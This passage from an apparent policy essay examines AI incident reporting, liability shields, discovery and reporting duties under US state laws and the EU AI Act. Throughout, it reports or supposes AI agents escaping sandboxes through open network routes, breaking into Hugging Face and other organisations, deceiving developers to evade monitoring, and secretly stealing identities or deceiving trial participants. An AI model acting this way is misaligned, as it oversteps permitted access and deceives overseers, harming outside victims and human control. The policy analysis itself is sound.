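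The promise is fragile at the federal level too, because the task force urged agencies to be flexible, but each agency would still have to adopt its own policy. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties. A company that reported in the third month of a 12-month truce could therefore face a penalty case in the fourteenth month, unless the agency had promised in writing not to use the report. By then the report would be in the agency's files and discoverable in private lawsuits.

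Developers that follow the October guidance on training and testing incidents are in a similar position. Hoefer says the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA. Because it is voluntary, it cannot create a privilege or bind a court. A report written in response to it has only the protection that existing law provides. In a private lawsuit, that means privilege, work product and Rule 407, which give patchy protection. If the developer sends the report to an agency, the agency may be able to withhold the confidential commercial parts from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still demand the whole report from the developer.

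The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may cover part of such a report. It protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or with one another, including technical details such as a security vulnerability and how an attacker could exploit it. In the invented report, a technical description of the open network route might qualify. The fact that engineers had flagged it on 10 April probably would not, because nobody needs that date to defend a network. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that a lapse in the act's liability protections could affect companies' decisions about whether to disclose. Congress has since extended those protections with a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to extend them through 2035 in the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports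 in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

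## The case for leaving incident reports open to the courts

In the autumn of 2026, while the White House looked for ways to spare some companies legal trouble, several members of Congress tried to make AI developers easier to sue. On 7 October, Representative Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as a way to help third parties sue, which would include a company whose servers were attacked by somebody else's agent. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would be responsible for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

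At the start of that month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would expose both developers and operators to civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Such bills may do better in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation that covers company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, citing Reuters.

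These measures concern who should pay for harm. But anyone who wants injured people to win more lawsuits has reason to want them to have good evidence, and the best evidence after an AI incident is often the developer's own account.

### Evidence that only the developer holds

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, wrote in a July summary of a model liability bill, "Victims can't prove what they can't see." A few companies make the decisions about design, training and safety in private, so an outsider usually needs the company's files to prove that one of those decisions was careless.

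The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the NTIA that a plaintiff may lack the information even to establish a basic case. A federal judge can dismiss a complaint that does not allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, often before the plaintiff has obtained any internal documents through discovery. The outside company's lawyers could quickly draft a complaint from the four sentences of the invented report.

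Twenty-three state and territory attorneys general also favoured openness. In a comment that the NTIA quotes, they wrote that if the law required appropriate disclosure about high-risk AI systems, people could decide for themselves which systems were fair. The comment was about how systems work in general, so it supports open incident reports only indirectly. Attorneys general also need the reports less than private plaintiffs do, because they can issue subpoenas before they sue.

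Supporters of a shield can reasonably reply that, under a use restriction like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act, a well-funded plaintiff could usually still reconstruct most of the report from the developer's other records.

The answer fails when the report contains the only analysis of the cause. Logs can show that an agent left its sandbox through an open network route, but they may not show why it looked for one. Suppose the developer's researchers spent three weeks rerunning the model and concluded that its training had rewarded it for getting around obstacles. If they recorded this finding only in the report to the government, the plaintiff would have to repeat the work. That would take access to the model, a lot of computing power and an expert who knew what to look for, and the developer might have retired the model by then. A judge could order access but might well decide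 that the cost was out of proportion to the claim. The plaintiff's lawyers could still question the researchers under oath. Moran's bill protects "communications" and "materials", which arguably do not include what a person remembers, though the developer's lawyers would dispute that reading.

Supporters of a shield also answer that plaintiffs gain nothing from a report that is never written. The strength of that answer depends on how many reports a shield would add. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has ten incidents a year and would report four of them without a shield and nine with one. The five extra reports would take nothing away from the people harmed in those incidents, and they might prevent harm to others. But the people harmed in the other four would lose evidence they would otherwise have had. Real figures would do much to settle the argument.

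This answer is weaker for Moran's bill, because the bill requires the reports it protects. Without that protection, plaintiffs would at least get a cautiously worded report in every case the law covers.

### Liability as the reason to take care

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for using lawsuits to control the risks of advanced AI. He starts from what economists call a negative externality, in which a developer collects the profits from a powerful system while other people bear part of the risk. Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, can make the developer pay for the harm it causes. A developer that expects to pay will spend money on prevention and look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

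Strangers need legal recourse more than customers do. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that a customer who gets hurt can switch to a competitor, but someone with no connection to the developer has no such leverage. Weil also doubts that negligence law would do enough. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI developers, asking only whether a company followed well-established safety practices.

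Weil therefore prefers strict liability, under which even a careful defendant pays for the harm it causes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting, where the law already works this way.

Ordinary damages can't deter the very worst outcomes, because no company could pay for them and the courts might not survive them. Weil's solution is to add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that putting the system to work carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

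0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each of the hundred plaintiffs would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil calls these "near-miss" cases, but people have been hurt in them. In the vocabulary of incident reporting they are incidents that narrowly missed being catastrophes.

Weil concedes that the law would have to change first. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are a high multiple of the harm, which in the drug trial is 200. Weil would rather have legislatures make the change than wait for judges to do it. The plan would also fail if AI systems rarely caused small harms before large disasters, or if the precautions that prevent small harms did little to prevent the disasters.

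Neither the 2024 essay nor the 2025 one discusses shields for incident reports, but shields would make the plan harder to carry out. To set the punitive award, a jury must estimate how much worse the harm could have been. Weil expects the jury to rely on expert witnesses and on how the system failed. The best account of the failure will often be the developer's investigation, which a shield would keep from the jury.

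Weil's plan would also give developers a much stronger reason to leave things out of incident reports. Suppose an engineer drafts, "With wider network access, the system could have done far more damage." Today, a plaintiff who couldn't show malice or recklessness would usually get little extra money from that sentence. Under Weil's rule, it might help win most of a $2 billion award, so a company lawyer would delete it, even though it is the sentence other developers most need to read.

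Compulsory insurance might help. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that they have to persuade an insurer that a system is safe enough to cover. An insurer could demand incident records before setting a price. The records would then reach somebody with money at stake, though not necessarily other developers.

A shield can weaken deterrence by reducing what a developer expects to pay for harm. Suppose a failure is certain to cause $10 million of harm unless the developer spends $6 million to prevent it, so society gains from prevention. If the victim has an 80 percent chance of winning with the incident report in evidence, the developer expects to pay $8 million and will spend the $6 million. If a shield cuts the victim's chance to 50 percent, the expected payment falls to $5 million and the developer won't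 pay for prevention. This assumes that the developer would have written the same report without a shield. If it would have kept quiet, the victim's chance would have been 50 percent anyway, and the shield doesn't weaken deterrence. The loss of deterrence, like the loss of compensation, therefore comes from reports that companies would have written without a shield.

The deterrence argument has support in both parties. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin says that "opening the courtroom" to victims will force companies to design for safety. The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court.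 A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists among its supporters the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, whose members earn their living from such suits. Some of the people who proposed a safe harbor also had a connection to those who would benefit, having worked for a developer it would protect.

The Trump administration relies on deterrence too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Relying on lawsuits instead of rules makes it more important what evidence juries are allowed to see.

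Existing law probably can't do this job. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to hold companies responsible for what their systems do. If Weil is right about current law, developers that hide incidents for fear of lawsuits may be overestimating the risk. The bills of October 2026 would increase that risk.

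### What lawsuits bring to light

A lawsuit can also inform people outside the case. The Ford memorandum that the Ninth Circuit cited in Dowling became notorious because a plaintiff's lawyers obtained it and used it in court. Lawsuits have begun to reveal AI companies' records too. California's complaint against OpenAI made public the company's own count of how often it had lost control of agents in testing.

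In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. McGregor notes that about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the result, and sees the verdict as a sign that courts will treat software as a product that can be defective. One internal document can be used in many of these suits, because lawyers in later cases can request whatever earlier plaintiffs used. The verdict alone does not show how far the jury relied on the companies' own documents. But it gives technology companies a reason to worry about their internal research on harm, and McGregor thinks this kind of worry already discourages them from cataloguing AI incidents.

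A narrow shield would leave much of this intact. Under Moran's bill or CIRCIA, a document like the Ford memorandum would stay open to discovery, because the company made that analysis for its own purposes and not solely to report an incident to the government. The loss-of-control count is a harder case. If OpenAI had first compiled it for a protected filing, the company would have argued that the state could not use it.

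Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to publish safety information. Judges can seal commercially sensitive documents, and most civil cases settle. McGregor mentions that Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a suit over a teenager's suicide. A settlement may compensate the family, but it ends the search for documents and often requires both sides to keep what they found confidential. A case that goes to trial can take years, while developers now release new models every few months and an engineer may need to know within days how an agent escaped.

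Voluntary reports and lawsuits tend to produce different information. Other developers can quickly learn about a technical fault from a voluntary report. An opposing lawyer who can demand company email is more likely to find out that a manager knew about the fault and released the product anyway. Companies rarely volunteer this, with or without legal protection.

### Moving documents behind the shield

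If the law protects one kind of document, companies have an incentive to put their most damaging findings in it. The law already protects some communications with lawyers. McGregor recommends passing incidents through in-house counsel so that companies will be willing to record more of them, but a plaintiff would see this as a way to hide evidence.

A statutory shield could give companies another place to keep their analysis from plaintiffs. A company could arrange its work to fit the "sole purpose" clause in Moran's bill. After an incident, its lawyers could tell the investigators to write their analysis only in the draft for Commerce, so that it has a single purpose. The team that repairs the sandbox would get a one-line ticket naming the network setting to change, with nothing in it that a plaintiff could use.

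The arrangement has drawbacks for the company. Engineers who never see the analysis may fix one way the failure can happen and miss others. If they do see it and rely on it, it has served a purpose beyond the legal one, and a judge may order the company to hand it over. Courts normally expect the party claiming a privilege to prove that it applies, so the company would have to explain who read the document and why.

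Supporters of a shield can also argue that it would make hidden documents more useful. When a company sends its analysis to a lawyer, no one outside learns anything. If it sent the same analysis to Commerce under a shield, the plaintiff still wouldn't get it, but the government could warn other people. This argument works only for analyses that would otherwise have gone to lawyers. A new shield might also draw in those that engineers would have written in an ordinary ticket or chat thread.

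One possible remedy is to protect opinions and leave facts open, as some courts have done under the self-critical analysis privilege, but the two can be hard to separate. In the invented incident, the date on which the agent escaped is a fact. "The alarm failed because the night team had stopped reading alerts" is partly a fact and partly a judgement about how much that fact mattered, and it is what the plaintiff most wants. Courts have faced similar disputes over hospitals' patient-safety records. A duty to preserve logs and give the victim a plain factual account would be easier to enforce, though a company could still withhold its explanation of the cause.

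### Who opposes immunity, and who opposes a shield

Many objections to protecting AI companies are objections to immunity, and people who make them could consistently accept a use restriction. In 2025 a Senate Commerce Committee document criticized a proposed ban on state regulation of AI because it would block wrongful-death cases, even when the deaths were easily avoidable. A use restriction would still allow those cases, although it may make some of them harder to prove. Weil likewise objects to rules that let developers escape the cost of the risks they create.

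OpenAI has also opposed broad immunity. In June 2026 it published a plan for federal regulation that called for compulsory incident reports and said the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, comments that this is a stance and not yet a legal standard, because the plan does not define the duty of care, decide who may sue, or explain whether following the rules would protect a company from liability or only count in its favour. Two months earlier OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The two positions are compatible because the bill's protection is conditional rather than blanket, though a reader who knew only the June plan would probably be surprised that OpenAI had backed the bill.

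Conditions like those in SB 3444 might address critics' fear that a shield would protect the worst conduct. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect a developer only if it published safety reports, and only with proof that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The RISE Act also excludes recklessness, and the text on congress.wiki preserves state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. Lawmakers could attach similar conditions to a use restriction, so that a developer that ignored a grave warning or hid an incident would lose the protection for its report, an exception that Moran's bill lacks.

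Such a condition can fail if the plaintiff has to prove recklessness to get the report, because the evidence of recklessness might be in the report itself. In the invented report, for example, the engineers' warning of 10 April might show that managers knew of the danger and carried on. A judge could read the report privately and decide whether it shows recklessness. Alternatively, the law could make the developer prove that it had not been reckless, which would force it to open more of its files in exchange for protection.

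The CLAIM Act suggests a different approach, in which a developer must pay for harm whether or not it was careful. The warning of 10 April would then matter much less, because the plaintiff would not need it to establish liability and the developer would lose less by admitting it, though it could still lead to punitive damages. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped to design, is similar. Suppose that a user tells an agent to start a profitable online business and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under current law, as Weil describes it, the victims must identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take. SB 358 would instead require them to show that the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Most of that evidence concerns what the agent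 did, and may be available in logs.

A legislature could therefore combine strict liability with a use restriction. Victims would have less to prove, and developers could write more honestly about their mistakes. Trahan has not proposed this. The FRONTIER Act would compel reports without keeping them out of court, and her CLAIM Act would make the lawsuits easier to win. That puts her closest, among legislators with AI bills, to the view that reports should stay open.

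The combination would also make silence more tempting when the victim does not know what happened. A developer under strict liability can expect to pay in full as soon as the victim finds out, however careful it was. A use restriction doesn't remove that temptation, because a name and a date are enough for the victim to start looking for other evidence.

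## The case for requiring reports by law

A legislature can also counter the temptation to stay silent by requiring reports. A driver who hits a parked car must leave a name and gets no legal protection in return. Supporters of compulsory reporting would treat AI developers similarly. They argue that if developers must report or pay a penalty, the state doesn't need to offer them legal protection in exchange for disclosure, and victims keep evidence that such protection could deny them.

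A legal duty to report also binds competitors that would stay out of a voluntary scheme, and it stops companies from choosing when to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, under no such duty, waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

Data-breach laws offer some evidence that reporting duties work. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report breaches to state attorneys general, who can take action against them. The laws cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care. But the theft of a customer database is easier to recognise than misbehaviour by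 an AI agent, and the number of complaints doesn't measure how candid the reports were.

No US federal law imposes a general duty on AI developers to report incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists narrower rules that might apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone if no such incident or breach results.

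### What the laws demand and what they protect

Three states have gone further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, which California adopted first and New York and Illinois then followed. The texts are the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. All three apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

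- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
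- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, an approach that Wei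 and Heim think may suit severe AI incidents generally.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
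| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
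| Public access | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Confidential under Article 78 |
| Limit on use in court | None | None | None | None |
| Limit on enforcers' use | None | None | None | None |

The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has a duty to report, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it.

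Of the shields described earlier, the state laws offer little beyond a public-records exemption. A plaintiff can still demand the developer's copy and read it to a jury. Each law also states that it is not intended to "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Agencies may also share the reports. California's reports may go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general, who may later sue the developer, receives the report directly.

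A developer might still claim the self-critical analysis privilege, since the reasoning in Dowling favours assessments that the government requires. But the state laws require only a short description of the event, which is a poor fit for a privilege that protects opinions.

Each state law also lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter. Moran's bill has a seven-day deadline, which might be strict enough for California but probably not for New York or Illinois. In that case, a developer in California could file a single report, covered by the federal shield.

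Article 78 of the EU act requires authorities to protect confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets. It does not stop the AI Office from using a report to investigate or fine the company that sent it. Most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery, so private plaintiffs there are less likely to see the developer's copy of the report. But the EU's revised product liability rules let a court order a company to disclose evidence once an injured person has made a plausible case.

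### Incidents below the threshold

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. This is unsurprising under the law's definition, since nobody was killed or physically injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is more open to argument, because it excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and a hacking test may not be one. But for that clause to apply, the agents would have had to deceive OpenAI itself, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

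Other serious events fall outside the definition. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would have no duty under the first clause to report the theft until somebody was hurt. An agent that escaped and destroyed $900 million of business records without injuring anyone would probably not trigger the duty either. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' standard.

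Developers still choose whether to report most incidents, and the state laws have not settled the dispute over legal shields for those reports. A developer that voluntarily reports a less serious incident may even get less protection than one that reports a death. California exempts reports of a "critical safety incident" from its public-records law, but a report of something milder might not qualify. It would then depend on the general exemptions for trade secrets and similar material.

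EU law has a similar gap. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face attack arguably fits none of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

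Thresholds can also exclude developers whose models could cause harm. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York for defining its reporting duty by computing power, since a smaller model can do damage if someone gives it tools and autonomy. They would base the duty on what an agent can do and where people use it. Matias and Zhang would also extend it to companies further along the supply chain, because the original developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn of an incident.

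One response is to lower the threshold. GovAI would add near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Hospital data suggest that a high threshold can exclude most incidents. In one study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82 percent caused none. A duty limited to major harm would have excluded more than 99 percent of those reports.

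But a low threshold could bring the agency more reports than it can handle. Another medical estimate that Wei and Heim cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If that ratio held for AI, ten harmful incidents a year could bring 3,000 near misses, and someone would have to read each report. AI near misses are also hard to count. An agent that tries a blocked network port, fails and returns to its task may have shown a dangerous tendency, or it may have made a routine error. If every such attempt required a report, a company running thousands of agents could be filing reports constantly.

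Vague wording gives companies an excuse not to report. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, facing unclear rules on which safety documents to submit, denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. Precise wording can also create loopholes. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Legislators could close a similar loophole for AI by removing the bodily injury requirement from the clause on stolen model weights.

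### What OpenAI's report to the EU led to

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, although it was unclear whether OpenAI had to. The office had just gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to Fischer and Presta, the office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

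In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, as saying the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

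The AI Office had not begun formal proceedings by early December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the office could begin them in December or January.

OpenAI went to the regulator, possibly without any obligation to do so, and a few months later it faced the prospect of a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover. A lawyer advising the next developer could conclude that it is safer not to report an incident if nobody outside the company knows about it.

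But OpenAI would probably have faced questions anyway, since Hugging Face knew about the attack. On that view, the AI Office objected to what the disclosure left out, and the sensible response is to send a fuller one next time. A developer's choice between these readings will depend largely on how likely the incident is to become known some other way. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on that episode too, so the investigation has evidently not persuaded the company to stop reporting incidents that outsiders already know about. Its effect on the reporting of incidents that nobody else has noticed is much harder to observe.

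According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if those fail. It could publicly promise to answer a prompt and full report with a dialogue, and to reserve formal demands for companies that withhold information. A report could still be used as evidence, but developers would have less reason to fear that sending one would start a case.

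### Complying with a thin report

Even a duty with a perfect threshold guarantees only that a report arrives. Suppose that the Illinois law is in force and that the outside company in the invented incident is a clinic. The agent's changes to its records lead a nurse to give a patient the wrong dose, so the developer has lost control of a model and caused bodily injury. It might file this:

> On 3 May, a model under test acted outside its test environment and altered a clinic's records. A patient was injured as a result. The incident qualifies as a loss of control causing bodily injury.

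The report contains the three things Illinois requires: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" describing it. It omits the engineers' warning of 10 April, the 48 days that passed before anyone noticed, and the open network route that other developers would want to check for. The California and New York forms add only whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

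If the developer learned of the event and the injury on 20 June, Illinois and New York would give it until 23 June to report, and California until 5 July. A short report is sometimes honest, because the developer may not know the cause after three days. But under all three laws a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more and does not have to, so the short report can also be the final one. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, write that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

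The laws ban some materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Leaving out the April warning would probably not violate that ban, since everything in the report is true and the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Legislators could require more detail, but the fines would also have to be large enough. Suppose that a law required developers to report prior warnings, and that admitting the April warning would add $10 million to what the developer expected to pay in lawsuits. With a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, the developer would save money by leaving the warning out, even if the state was certain to discover the omission. The EU's maximum could change that calculation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million. A one-in-twenty chance of paying the full amount has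 an expected cost of

0.05 × €600 million = €30 million,

which is enough to make candour the cheaper choice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* confirms that the AI Office can fine developers for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests. It first has to ask the right question, though, and then find out that the answer was incomplete.

Employees and auditors can help a regulator find out what a company's report leaves out. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had flagged the network route would be well placed to notice its absence from the report, though one patient's injury might not meet the standard for danger. From 2028, Illinois will also require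 large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check, among other things, whether the company follows its own published process for identifying and responding to incidents. New York's office can write rules that require more information after an incident.

These measures work best when the company has kept written records. Wei and Heim warn that companies may keep fewer records if they fear that reports and documents will end up in litigation. A developer that expects auditors, regulators and plaintiffs to read its analysis could ask engineers to discuss the cause of an incident only in meetings. A duty to report what the company knows does not require it to investigate thoroughly, and the state laws do not require an analysis of the cause.

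The US Constitution does little to stop legislatures from making companies report. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves, but since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court has refused to extend this privilege to corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it held that an employee in charge of company records must produce them even when doing so might incriminate the employee personally. A legislature can therefore make a developer report an incident that might amount to a crime without offering anything in return.

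The developer's employees do have the privilege against self-incrimination. A manager who read the warning of 10 April and let the test go ahead could refuse to tell a government investigator why, if the answer might help prosecute the manager. Prosecution would be difficult under current law, but Merken and Scarcella note that the Justice Department could argue that a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably tell the manager to say nothing.

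A private employer can usually dismiss someone who refuses to answer its investigators, because the Fifth Amendment restrains only the government. But a manager who knows that the company must pass the answers on to the state has good reason to say little. The government can overcome the privilege against self-incrimination by granting the manager immunity for the testimony, as it did in Kastigar, though it would then still be exchanging protection for candour, with the employee instead of the company.

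European companies have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but could not force a company to admit the infringement in its answers. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, a developer would have to tell the AI Office when its engineers flagged the network route, but would not have to admit that ignoring them was illegal.

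### A duty for serious events and a protected channel for the rest

Several researchers would combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a single national framework with three reporting routes. Organisations would have to report listed incidents, people and groups could volunteer others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could submit what they found. Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had left incidents unrecorded and produced data that researchers could not compare.

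Letting the public report incidents would make silence riskier for a developer, since somebody else might report first. The three state laws already let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Dixon and Frase also propose an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents. This would address the lack of detail in reports better than a longer form could, because the investigators would write the explanation themselves.

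Wei and Heim reach a similar design after reviewing incident reporting in nine US industries. In those industries, compulsory systems generally cover severe harm, while systems for near misses tend to be voluntary. They attribute this division to purpose, since some systems exist to hold companies responsible and others to learn from mistakes. A single system rarely does both well, because the threat of a fine deters people from reporting the mistakes that would teach the most. A government that wants both may need separate systems. Wei and Heim also note that voluntary systems commonly offer limited protection from liability, and that an agency without enforcement powers may find it easier to win trust, as NASA has with its aviation reporting programme. In EU aviation law, Regulation 376/2014 already combines compulsory and voluntary reporting.

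Companies may decline to use the voluntary channel even when they are protected. The US railway regulator set up a programme modelled on NASA's, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers may be reluctant too, because they compete fiercely and already guard technical details about their models. The risk of low participation is the main argument for GovAI's version, which pairs compulsory near-miss reports with a pilot safe harbor.

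A mixed system also needs a way to decide which channel an incident belongs in. If only the voluntary channel has a shield, a developer has a reason to call its incident minor. The developer would often be the first to make that judgement, for example when deciding whether a model's deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law could withdraw the shield from any voluntary report that should have been compulsory, but a developer that was unsure which channel applied might then file nothing. Moran's bill avoids the problem for the events on its list by shielding compulsory reports, but this withholds them from the victims of the most serious incidents.

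An incident can also prove more serious after the developer reports it. Suppose the developer voluntarily reports a near miss on 1 July, believing that the clinic restored its records in time, and in August the clinic discovers that a patient received the wrong dose. If the July report then lost its protection, developers would learn that voluntary reports were protected only when the incident turned out to be harmless, which they cannot know when they file. The law could instead keep the July report protected and require a new, unprotected report in August stating what happened and when. The patient could use the August report in a lawsuit.

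## Does fear of litigation keep AI developers silent?

Protection from lawsuits can lead to more incident reports only if the risk of lawsuits keeps developers from writing them. This is hard to check because outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies successfully hide. Most of the evidence comes from incidents that companies kept quiet at first, until they disclosed them or someone else found out.

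### Eight years of asking for reports

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. The plan was for companies and governments to keep their own catalogues and share them. In June 2026 McGregor wrote that this had not happened, and blamed tort law for much of the companies' reluctance. Cataloguing an AI incident documents a harm, which a plaintiff must prove to win damages, so the companies that best understand a failure have the most reason not to write about it.

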